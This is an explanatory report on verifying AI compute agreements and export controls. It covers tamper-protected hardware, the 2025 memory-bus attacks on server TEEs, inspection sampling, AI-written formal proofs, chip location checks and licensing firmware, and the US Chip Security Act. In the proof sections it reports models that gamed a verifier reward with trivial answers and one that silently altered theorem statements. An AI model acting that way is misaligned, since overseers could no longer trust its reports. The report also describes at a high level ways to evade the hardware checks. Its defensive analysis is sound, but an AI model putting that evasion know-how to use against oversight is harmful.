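Banks and cloud companies have long kept their most valuable keys in tamper-protected devices. The American standard FIPS 140 defines four security levels, and devices at level 3 and above must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. Staat and colleagues describe a level 3 module from Amazon with a hard metal case that has a tamper switch. IBM's 4767, certified at level 4, is a plug-in card protected by a mesh and by voltage and temperature sensors.

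In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the level 4 rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model, the 4758, but they used commands its software accepted and left the casing intact. A proof that the software interface keeps keys secret addresses this kind of failure.

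This record is only limited evidence about AI chips. The certified devices handle far less heat and data than AI chips do, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that adapting them may require substantial work. The makers of these devices also disclose little about how the protection works. A rival government can't assess a secret design, and publishing a design that relies on secrecy may weaken it.

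The evidence from arms control is less encouraging. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that people have defeated some Cold War seals, though they think it would be difficult to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's accelerators. They expect that states can probably break the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

### Attacks on server processors in 2025

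The TEEs in ordinary servers don't have such enclosures. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on them, all of which place a device on the connection between the processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX and TDX are Intel's TEEs, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| Attack | Class | Equipment cost | Consequence | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
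| WireTap | Passive reading of DDR4 memory traffic | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX attestation reports | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Active interference with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Access to memory protected by SGX and SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope, partial protection on some newer chips; AMD: no fix planned for this class |
| TEE.fail | Passive reading of DDR5 memory traffic | Under $1,000 | Theft of keys from TDX and SEV-SNP systems; Nvidia's GPU protection also compromised | Intel: out of scope; AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |

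The cost figure for WireTap comes from the forum essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and the figure for Battering RAM comes from The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. A later report in The Hacker News (2025) says there is no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside research.

TEE.fail is the most damaging of these attacks for AI governance. Attackers who steal a processor's attestation key can run AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs with no protection and still present reports that the protection was on. The researchers also stole a signing key from OpenSSL, even though its code was written so that timing reveals nothing about the key. Engineers can prove that property, but the attack wouldn't invalidate the proof, because the proof's model of the machine doesn't include someone watching the memory traffic.

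Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption had never promised protection against attackers with physical access, and that it would not register a vulnerability. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also places physical attacks out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits several of the researchers behind Battering RAM. Security writer Bruce Schneier criticizes this position in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to protect against.

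Intel advises customers to find out who physically holds the machines they rely on. The forum essay proposes adding a signed statement from the operator that a machine is in its guarded building. This makes sense for a company renting computers from Google, whose guards keep thieves out. Under a treaty, the operator is the suspect, so the assurance has to come from joint guards or from an enclosure that the operator can't open unnoticed. FlexHEG puts the accelerator's memory inside the enclosure, so an attacker would have to get through the enclosure before trying a similar attack.

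### Covert and open cheating

Tamper evidence can be enough against a state that wants to cheat undetected, because a broken seal exposes it. Each altered device and each person who knows about the cheating adds to the risk of exposure. Petrie and Aarne mention that dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in the technical changes that let its cars pass emissions tests. A state's effort to cheat might involve hundreds of people.

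An open cheat is a state that has decided to leave the agreement and only needs its chips to keep working, so broken seals and missing reports no longer matter to it. Against this adversary, the device has to disable the accelerator before anyone can disable the device. The state can sacrifice chips while its engineers practise, and a method that destroys two chips in five would still leave 60,000 from a fleet of 100,000. Speed also matters, because 200 teams that each took a day per chip would need 500 days to free the whole fleet, but at an hour per chip they would need about two months of eight-hour days.

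Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and concludes that hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency do. This argument is convincing for covert cheating that requires laboratory work on each chip, but weaker for a state that can't buy more chips and might spend more than the purchase price to unlock one. The 2025 attacks also show that attackers don't need a laboratory when a product has no enclosure. Tamper evidence can be enough for a treaty that only verifies compliance, but a treaty that promises to stop violations needs hardware that destroys the chip when it detects tampering, which means false alarms would destroy chips too.

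### How many enclosures to inspect

If a fraction $f$ of enclosures has been opened and an inspector notices an opened one with probability $q$, then $n$ random inspections find at least one with probability

$$P=1-(1-fq)^n.$$

| Share opened | Chance of noticing | Inspections | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
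| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

The 78 per cent figure assumes that the inspections are independent. As with altered chips, inspectors may miss the same trick every time, and an even chance of that cuts the figure to about 48 per cent. Using two unrelated methods, such as seals and radio measurements, is more effective than doing twice as many inspections with one. Checking an enclosure doesn't destroy the device, as imaging a chip's circuits does, so inspectors can check large samples and both sides can examine the same device.

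Petrie and Aarne note that a cheating owner could report altered devices as lost. If an owner opened 1,000 of 100,000 enclosures and reported all 1,000 as lost or scrapped, inspectors would find no opened enclosures among the rest. The agreement therefore has to require owners to produce the remains of scrapped devices, and it has to treat missing devices as opened.

These numbers are reassuring about stolen computing power. A cheat who tampers with 0.1 per cent of a 100,000-chip fleet frees only 100 chips, far too few for a frontier training run. The numbers are less reassuring about stolen keys, because a cheat may need only one. If the cheat has opened a single enclosure in that fleet, 300 inspections have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, and 3,000 have a 3 per cent chance.

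How much an attacker gains from one stolen key depends on the rest of the system. The forum essay says that the TEE.fail researchers forged a report with meaningless contents that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. If the inspecting party accepts any genuine key, an attacker can use one stolen key to forge reports for any number of machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a stolen key could also make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A register that ties each key to one chip at one address limits the damage, because reports that credit one chip with the work of a thousand will stand out.

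Even then, a stolen key could defeat the operation count. Each flexHEG device accepts the logs that other devices send with their data. A computer holding one device's key could pass results from thousands of undeclared chips into the declared cluster, with a log that records almost no computation behind them. The total would then be wrong even though the code that merges the logs worked exactly as proved. Revoking the key would stop this, but only after someone discovered the theft. Inspectors have a better chance of finding the cable or regular supply of disks needed to bring the results into the cluster, since both are easier to spot than a hole 0.3 mm wide.

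## How far AI lowers the cost of proof

Few governments would pay as much to formally verify a whole compliance device as the original seL4 proof cost, especially if the device's rules are meant to change. AI has made writing the proof much cheaper. The remaining costs are writing the specification, modelling the hardware, repairing the proof after changes and persuading outsiders to accept it.

The budget below is for a component that would have taken 10 person-years to verify before AI. All the shares are assumed, and real projects will differ.

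| Work | Assumed share | Before AI | Proof writing ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 14% | 1.4 person-years | 1.4 |
| Hardware modelling | 8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Proof writing | 70% | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Repairs after changes | 4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Persuading outsiders | 4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100% | 10.0 | 3.7 |

If proof writing makes up a share $s$ of the cost and becomes $k$ times cheaper, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

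$$(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}=0.30+\frac{0.70}{10}=0.37,$$

a fall of 63 per cent. Specification and hardware modelling now make up 59 per cent of what remains. Even free proofs would only bring the total down to 3.0 person-years. If a suspicious rival made the work of persuasion five times as expensive, the total would rise from 3.7 to 5.3.

### Proofs about software

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether nine models could write small programs and prove that they met given specifications. On one set of exercises, GPT-5 succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time in Dafny but only 30.7 per cent in Verus, a proof tool for the Rust language. On a larger set in Lean, it succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Claude Opus succeeded 89.2 per cent of the time when the program already existed and only the Dafny proof was missing. The gap between languages matters because engineers write firmware mostly in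 C, sometimes in Rust and hardly ever in Dafny.

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) built *VeruSAGE-Bench* from real systems instead of exercises. They took 849 functions from eight Rust projects that experts had already proved correct, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a parser, and removed the proofs. Each model worked in a general-purpose coding agent, a program that lets it read files, run tools and try again.

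| Model | Released | Functions proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | $0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | $6.70 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | $13.70 |

Memorisation can't explain much of this. Opus 4.5 proved 93 per cent of the functions from an operating system whose authors had not yet released the code. The models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had left unfinished in an operating system project.

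However, the tasks contained some human help. Experts usually break a hard proof into smaller statements, called lemmas, and the benchmark kept the lemmas but removed their proofs. When Yang and colleagues took the lemmas out of the 460 tasks that had them, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92 to 87 per cent and its average cost rose to $52. On the hardest project, it proved only 41 per cent at $96 a task, or about $234 per successful proof, which is still cheap compared with an expert's time. A more serious limitation is that all this code was known to be correct. New firmware contains bugs, and when an agent can't prove a function correct, it may be unclear whether the proof is hard or the function is wrong.

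Published results for seL4 are lower, partly because they come from smaller models. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that AutoReal-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model, proved 51.67 per cent of the seL4 theorems it tried. A government could run a model of that size on its own computers instead of sending secret firmware to a foreign AI company. An earlier system, Selene, reached 27.06 per cent on a different selection of theorems. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4*, an online league table, lists Selene at 5.6 per cent and a newer system called Stepwise at 77.6 per cent. These scores clearly depend so much on the choice of theorems that they can't be treated as a single trend. In the same table, Sledgehammer, an automatic tool that uses no language model, scores 40.3 per cent.

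In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed that existing language models failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof tool. By July, an AI agent had achieved a much stronger result on material that is probably harder. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Anthropic's agent Claude Code on Iris, a logic for proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Proving one Iris lemma can take an expert days. They gave Claude Code one lemma at a time and allowed it up to 30 attempts. Using Opus 4.7, it proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI systems for the same proof language had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems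 they were tested on, which were mostly easier.

Iris has been public since 2015, so Opus 4.7 may have seen many of the original proofs in training. The 72 lemmas the model proved in an unfinished Lean version of Iris are somewhat better evidence, because nobody had yet translated them into Lean.

### A whole kernel in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a project that, unlike these tests, required an agent to plan the verification of a complete system. The two MIT researchers used Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework.

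For two people, that is less than seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's somewhat larger kernel. Even without the nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on reusable tools and libraries, seL4 took about 20 times as much work. AI doesn't account for the whole difference, since the researchers could build on Iris and the public Sail model of RISC-V processors. They are also leading experts, and they wrote about 160,000 words of instructions to the agents. Most instructions were short requests to finish a particular proof, while the long ones settled design questions.

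The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented cloud computers. A buyer who pays by use would probably pay more for the same computing. The agents read 174 billion tokens, nearly all from a cache, and that alone would cost $17,400 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens. Under either form of payment, the researchers' time almost certainly cost more than the computing.

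In some ways the theorem goes further than seL4's original one. It covers the exact binary, so the trusted computing base doesn't include the compiler, and it also covers the boot code, several processor cores and sudden power failures. But it assumes that memory holds the right kernel at every start, which secure boot would have to guarantee. The theorem also doesn't show that one program can't learn another's secrets, so the project doesn't measure how far AI would reduce the work on a secrecy theorem like seL4's.

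AI systems now also produce machine-checked proofs of research mathematics. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines a collection of proofs from August 2026 that an internal OpenAI model wrote and then formalised in Lean. The collection shows how quickly models are improving at long proofs, but the skill transfers only partly to firmware. A mathematical theorem is often short, uses definitions that many people have examined, and stays proved. In the hardest project in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, the average task came with 2,037 lines of specification written for that one system. Changes to firmware can also invalidate its proof, and somebody must describe the behaviour of the machine it runs on.

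### Assertions about circuits

Hardware engineers often state what a circuit must do in assertions, short formulas about its signals. For flexHEG's interlock, one might be:

```
block_end && !tag_ok |=> !release
```

In words, if a block has ended and its authentication tag is wrong, the interlock must not release the data in the next clock cycle. An automatic tool then looks for a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule. Such a tool did much of the search in the proof of the CHERIoT-Ibex processor, so an AI that writes proofs can save less work on circuits than on software. For circuits, AI could save more work by writing the assertions.

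That requires judgement. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes how requirements are scattered across prose, tables and timing diagrams, and an engineer has to connect them to particular signals in the design. A model can easily produce an assertion that is true but useless. Suppose a mistake in the interlock means that `block_end` goes high only when the tag is correct. The condition on the left of the assertion then never occurs, so the tool proves the assertion even though the circuit may still release forged blocks. *AssertLLM2* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for mostly measuring whether assertions were well formed and provable, rather than whether they would catch a design error.

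*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a broader job, the whole process of checking a circuit by simulation. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 21.05 per cent of 95 tasks. These tasks involve testing rather than proof, but both require working out from documents what a circuit should do. On this evidence, AI has cut costs much less for hardware than for software.

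*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports a more hopeful case. In a few weeks of evenings and weekends, one person directing multiple AI agents proved a theorem dating from 1990 and submitted a network based on it for manufacture as a chip. That person had spent about 15 years building formal reasoning systems, so this isn't evidence that an ordinary engineer could do the same. The paper concludes that AI has made candidate proofs and designs easier to produce but hasn't, by itself, reduced the effort needed to trust them.

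### Specifications and hardware models

Gaps in a specification become more dangerous when an AI system searches for any program and proof that satisfy it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that received a reward whenever Dafny's verifier accepted its work. Its answers soon became short and repetitive. The verifier correctly accepted some that returned a constant, which was enough to meet a weak specification, and others that called an existing helper function that already contained the answer.

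AI can help find such gaps. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests models on writing specifications from informal descriptions, and turns the results into programs that can run on concrete inputs. A good specification should accept correct behaviour and reject incorrect behaviour. For the update check, engineers could try a properly signed release from two years ago. If the specification allows it, they have found the missing rollback rule before anyone spends money on a proof. This works only for situations that a person or a model includes in the tests.

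Collins Aerospace (2026), a contractor in DARPA's PROVERS programme, proposes a different use for language models. Its engineers have them write higher-level descriptions, such as a model of the system's architecture or a specification of a data format, because people can inspect these more easily than code. This approach would suit flexHEG's update parser.

Writing a specification can expose a fault that no proof would. In xv6, a request to stop process 0 marked an unused entry in the process table, so a later program would stop as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the behaviour because its specification looked odd. A checker would have accepted that specification because it accurately described what the code did.

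Hardware modelling remains difficult because somebody has to compare the model with real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 test cases on a software emulator, ran the applicable ones on two processor designs as well, and found 35 differences from their model. For example, their modelled disk carried out requests in order, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They had to change the model and redo the related proofs. They also found an error in the public Sail model that could let one processor core restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed.

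Agents wrote more than 12,000 lines of assembly code for these tests, so AI saved labour here too. But a guarantee processor would include encryption circuits, tamper sensors and a connection to the accelerator, none of which the standard RISC-V model describes. Its designers would have to write models of these parts and test them against finished hardware.

### Repairs after a change

The work of maintaining proofs used to be a strong reason to avoid changing verified code. This work should have been especially hard for xv6, because the theorem is about one binary, and recompiling moves functions to new addresses and breaks proofs that mention the old ones. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times. For the 25 updates with surviving records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours and involved a new check in the source code, which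 changed the specification as well as the addresses.

AI might let the parties formally verify an urgent flexHEG patch in a day. Each government could then recheck the proof before signing. Checking everything in the xv6 project takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and a later version in Lean can be checked about five times as fast.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) covers a harder repair. A garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs, had gained support for data that changes after creation. This invalidated a central assumption of the old proof, and people worked with Codex to repair the proof. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes bugs in an AI-written compiler and updates the affected proofs automatically.

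*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) found that many AI-written proofs that broke when someone reorganised a program needed only a small standard edit. The study excluded changes to algorithms and data formats, but treaty rules may change in those ways. DARPA's *PROVERS* page lists reducing proof repair work among the programme's aims, along with tools that help ordinary software engineers design systems that are easy to prove.

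### Proofs from an untrusted machine

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many earlier attempts failed, so an AI system can fail 29 times and still produce a proof that passes on the thirtieth. The inspecting party can accept a proof written by its rival's model, but it still has to check that the model proved the right theorem by permitted means.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that the model sometimes changed a statement to make it easier to prove, without mentioning the change. The checker then accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. Two governments can catch this by each keeping a copy of the agreed theorem and comparing it with the one in the finished proof. Kan and colleagues automated a similar check with software that rejects a proof if the agent has altered or dropped the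 lemma, added an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or used a command that skips the proof.

These safeguards are necessary. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of one model's 44 apparently successful Lean proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. It cites another that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including theorems that are true only because their conditions can never be met. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about Lean's `native_decide` command, which accepts the output of compiled code and so adds the whole compiler to the trusted computing base. An outsider needs only minutes to list the commands and axioms a proof uses, but has to understand a theorem to see that its conditions are impossible.

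The checker may also be wrong. In the summer of 2026, researchers found a series of flaws in Lean that could make it accept false theorems, several of them with the help of AI:

- The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a flaw in the core checker. The recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs was not vulnerable.
- Six days later, Lean fixed a flaw that did defeat that procedure. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* recounts how a false result about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, passed both the official checker and a week-old version of an independent one called nanoda. The file took advantage of a different bug in each.
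- In August, Lean fixed several more, including one that an OpenAI researcher had found using internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two false proofs based on it, which nanoda rejected. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another of the flaws.
- Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw outside the core checker, found while using GPT-5.6. It made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct.

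Lean's developers fixed these flaws quickly, but a state that found another could keep it secret and submit a false proof about its firmware. The defence is to use several checkers, written by different teams and preferably for different proof languages. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate their whole proof from Rocq (the new name for Coq) to Lean, so outsiders can check it in a second system. The translation also exposed a fault in the tool that converts the Sail model to Lean. Governments should keep a signed copy of every proof file they accept and recheck it after each fix, so that they have evidence if a rival cheated.

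Outsiders can check what a theorem means by reading the definitions behind it, without reading the proof. For xv6, agents wrote about 1.27 million lines, but the meaning of the main theorem rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 generated from the Sail model. Reading those carefully still takes weeks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme of that name, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof becomes automatic, and writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it".

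AI can help with this reading, but who built the model matters again, because no small checker can confirm a model's opinion that a specification has no loopholes. A Chinese ministry could safely accept a proof that Claude wrote, but it would be unwise to rely on Claude's review of the specification and would want to use its own experts and models instead.

### Attackers have the same models

The AI search that finds proofs can also find weaknesses. Lean's core checker is open, and its users examine it more carefully than most software, yet models helped find serious flaws in it within a few weeks. Vendor firmware is often much larger, and fewer outsiders have examined it. The Lean cases don't show how quickly AI would find flaws in firmware or circuits, and the low scores in *DVBench* suggest that agents still understand circuits less well than code. But a compliance device must resist an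 owner who can study it for years using future models.

DARPA (2025) is optimistic, claiming that nothing protects systems against attack better than formal methods and that its tools could prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all American military systems. Ammann provides some evidence for this, noting that verified components from DARPA's HACMS programme, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Proofs also stay useful as models improve. A 2030 model may find bugs in a chip's firmware that a 2026 model missed, but a correct theorem still rules out the faults it covers as long as its assumptions hold.

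The opposing view is that attackers will ignore the proved code and use AI to search everything around it for flaws. Anjana Rajan of Atalanta argues in a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) that a whole system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved. This fits what happened with earlier verified software, where most bugs appeared at the boundary between proved and unproved code.

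ARIA's spending reflects both concerns. It moved £18 million set aside for training AI models into formal verification tools because AI was advancing faster than it had expected. A 2026 funding call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. The attacking teams' results may provide the best evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, since they would show where verified systems fail against people using current models.

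For flexHEG, defenders have better prospects than attackers in the parts small enough to prove completely, such as the update check, but worse prospects where the device relies on a chip maker's existing firmware or on silicon that nobody can patch. Rules for approving updates could widen the attackers' advantage. Suppose two rival governments must both sign every update, and one discovers a flaw that lets it cheat. Even if the other later finds the same flaw and has a proved repair ready within a day, the first can refuse to sign it.

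## Use in export controls: location checks and operating licences

Export controls avoid the deadlock over updates because one government writes the rules, and most makers of advanced AI chips are subject to its laws or those of its allies. The task is also narrower than verifying a treaty, since an exporting government mainly wants to know whether a chip is still in the country it was allowed into, such as Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of IFP, who says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers American export controls, has no reliable way to find out. It also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, were moved to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

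Location checks and operating licences could help enforce export controls. A location check shows roughly where a chip is. An operating licence makes the chip stop or slow down unless the authorities renew it. Both need much less code than monitoring a training run, so it is realistic to formally verify all of that code.

### Timing a chip's reply

A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key held in its hardware and sends it back. If the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds and signals travel $v$ kilometres per millisecond, the distance $D$ between server and chip satisfies

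$$D\le\frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most about 100 km. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to about 150 km. A cautious regulator would use the higher limit, because a determined smuggler could build a radio link faster than fibre.

Suppose a chip is licensed for a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. A reply after 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km of the server, or within 900 km if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. A reply after 40 milliseconds only puts the chip within 4,000 km, which includes both Johor and Shenzhen.

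The method can't prove that a chip is far from a server, because a smuggler can delay the replies. If BIS put its server in Shenzhen, a smuggler with a chip nearby could hold each reply for 40 milliseconds and make the chip appear to be in Malaysia. The servers therefore have to be near the permitted sites, where a fast reply proves that the chip is close because nobody can shorten the signal's travel time. Sites close to a forbidden border are still difficult. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out.

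Network congestion also adds delay, but repeating the test helps. Every reply gives a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, and the fastest of a hundred replies gives the tightest limit.

The time the chip takes to sign is harder to account for. If signing takes 50 milliseconds, it adds 5,000 km to the limit. Subtracting the usual signing time is risky, because a chip that signed in 10 milliseconds could then be 4,000 km away and appear to be next to the server. It is better for the chip and server to agree on a temporary secret key beforehand. The chip then only has to compute a short keyed fingerprint of the random number during the timed exchange, which takes very little time.

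This design adds a temporary key that must be kept secret from the chip's owner. If a bug lets the owner read it, they could use a laptop in Johor to answer every challenge while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The replies would all be correct and on time, so ordinary testing would probably never reveal the bug. A secrecy proof like those for seL4 would rule out such a bug.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes delay-based schemes as the most promising approach to location checks. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have already demonstrated one on Nvidia's H100. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate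 to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show which side of the narrow strait between Johor and Singapore a chip is on.

### Licences that run out

A location check gives the authorities information about where a chip is, but does not stop it from working. James Petrie's 2024 firmware design for enforcing chip export controls makes the chip stop or slow down unless it receives a fresh signed licence. This is called offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the authority. The owner could bring the licence into the data centre on a memory stick. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals, three of which include firmware-based offline licensing, and notes that such licensing reduces the work left for inspectors.

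A simple version works as follows. Each licence names a chip $i$, a serial number $n$ and an allowance $b$, such as 2,000 hours of operation. The chip stores the serial number $c$ of the last licence it accepted. If $K$ is the authority's public key and $\sigma$ the signature, the firmware accepts a new licence exactly when

$$i=\text{ID}\;\wedge\;n=c+1\;\wedge\;\text{verify}\bigl((i,n,b),\sigma,K\bigr).$$

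It then raises $c$ by one and adds $b$ to the chip's balance. The balance falls as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops. If the balance starts at zero, the theorem the government wants is that, at every moment,

$$\text{hours worked}\;\le\;b_1+b_2+\dots+b_c.$$

Tracking the hours left on a licence is harder than checking its signature. Permanent memory wears out if the firmware writes to it constantly, so a designer might save the balance only once an hour. An owner who cut the power every 59 minutes could then run the chip forever on one licence, because each restart would restore the old balance. An attempt to prove the firmware correct would fail and expose the mistake. One repair is to deduct each hour before it begins, although an honest owner then loses up to an hour's allowance in every power cut.

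Measuring the allowance in hours of operation also means the chip does not need a trustworthy way to tell the date. If a licence expired on a fixed date, the owner could try to extend it by setting the chip's clock back.

Location checks and operating licences work best together. A smuggled chip that never responds to a location challenge looks much like one that is broken, in storage or behind a failed network connection. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips are offline on a typical day, 200 stolen ones won't stand out among the 1,000 that don't respond. But if the authority renews licences only after a successful location check, an unresponsive chip stops working when its current licence expires. With 2,000-hour licences, a chip stolen just after renewal would run for about 83 days. Shorter licences reduce that period, but lawful owners' chips would also stop sooner if a technical failure at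 the licensing office prevented renewals.

The next table shows what verified firmware would contribute against the main ways of cheating, assuming the specification covers secrecy as well as correct signature checks.

| Way of cheating | Does verified firmware prevent it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a licence or reusing an old one | Yes, while the authority's signing key is safe | Several signers, so that one stolen key isn't enough |
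| Sending the chip a malformed or undocumented command that skips the check | Yes | A search for unproved processors that accept commands |
| Copying the chip's key with a physical attack | No | An enclosure; a register of keys |
| Keeping the chip silent | Not with a location check alone; an operating licence runs out | Visits to sites with silent chips |
| Renting the chip to a forbidden customer over the internet | No | Checks on cloud customers |
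| Using chips sold without the mechanism | No | Inventories and inspections |

A copied key can defeat both mechanisms. Another computer can use it to answer location challenges in place of the chip, and the authority may then renew the licence on the basis of those answers.

Remote rental is a larger gap because it needs no technical attack. A company in Beijing can rent a chip in Johor and train a model on it while the chip passes every location check and its firmware works as specified.

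### American law in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version published by the US Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the covered chips were high-performance AI chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a considerably weaker version in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, and the approved text doesn't force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Asianet Newsable, however, described the bill as mandating location verification, and a supporter quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* spoke of it in similar terms. Asianet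 Newsable also reported that the Justice Department had charged three people in March with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

A later version of the bill shows how both descriptions could arise. Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips but defines the term broadly. The mechanism could be timed location checks, periodic on-site audits, or regular statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a set area) or a location check that needs new hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness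 and certain other conditions held.

The amendment gives Commerce 210 days to report on possible mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. That rule may require companies to tell BIS if a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. Without such a requirement, investigators might never learn that a chip had failed to reply.

Within two years, Commerce would also have to assess stronger mechanisms, including the cost of defeating them on a large scale. Formal proof could help here, though the amendment doesn't require it. Formally verified firmware would remove some of the cheapest attacks, those that work through software and can be copied to every chip at almost no cost.

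The Act then became part of the negotiations over the defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reproduced a report that the Senate version would include the Act and two other chip bills. The House had passed its version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate version contained all three bills and that the Trump administration had not endorsed them.

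On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved including the Chip Security Act in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, and that the Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December the Act was likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed the package. If the final text keeps the June deadlines and takes effect in December, the final rule is due around the end of 2027.

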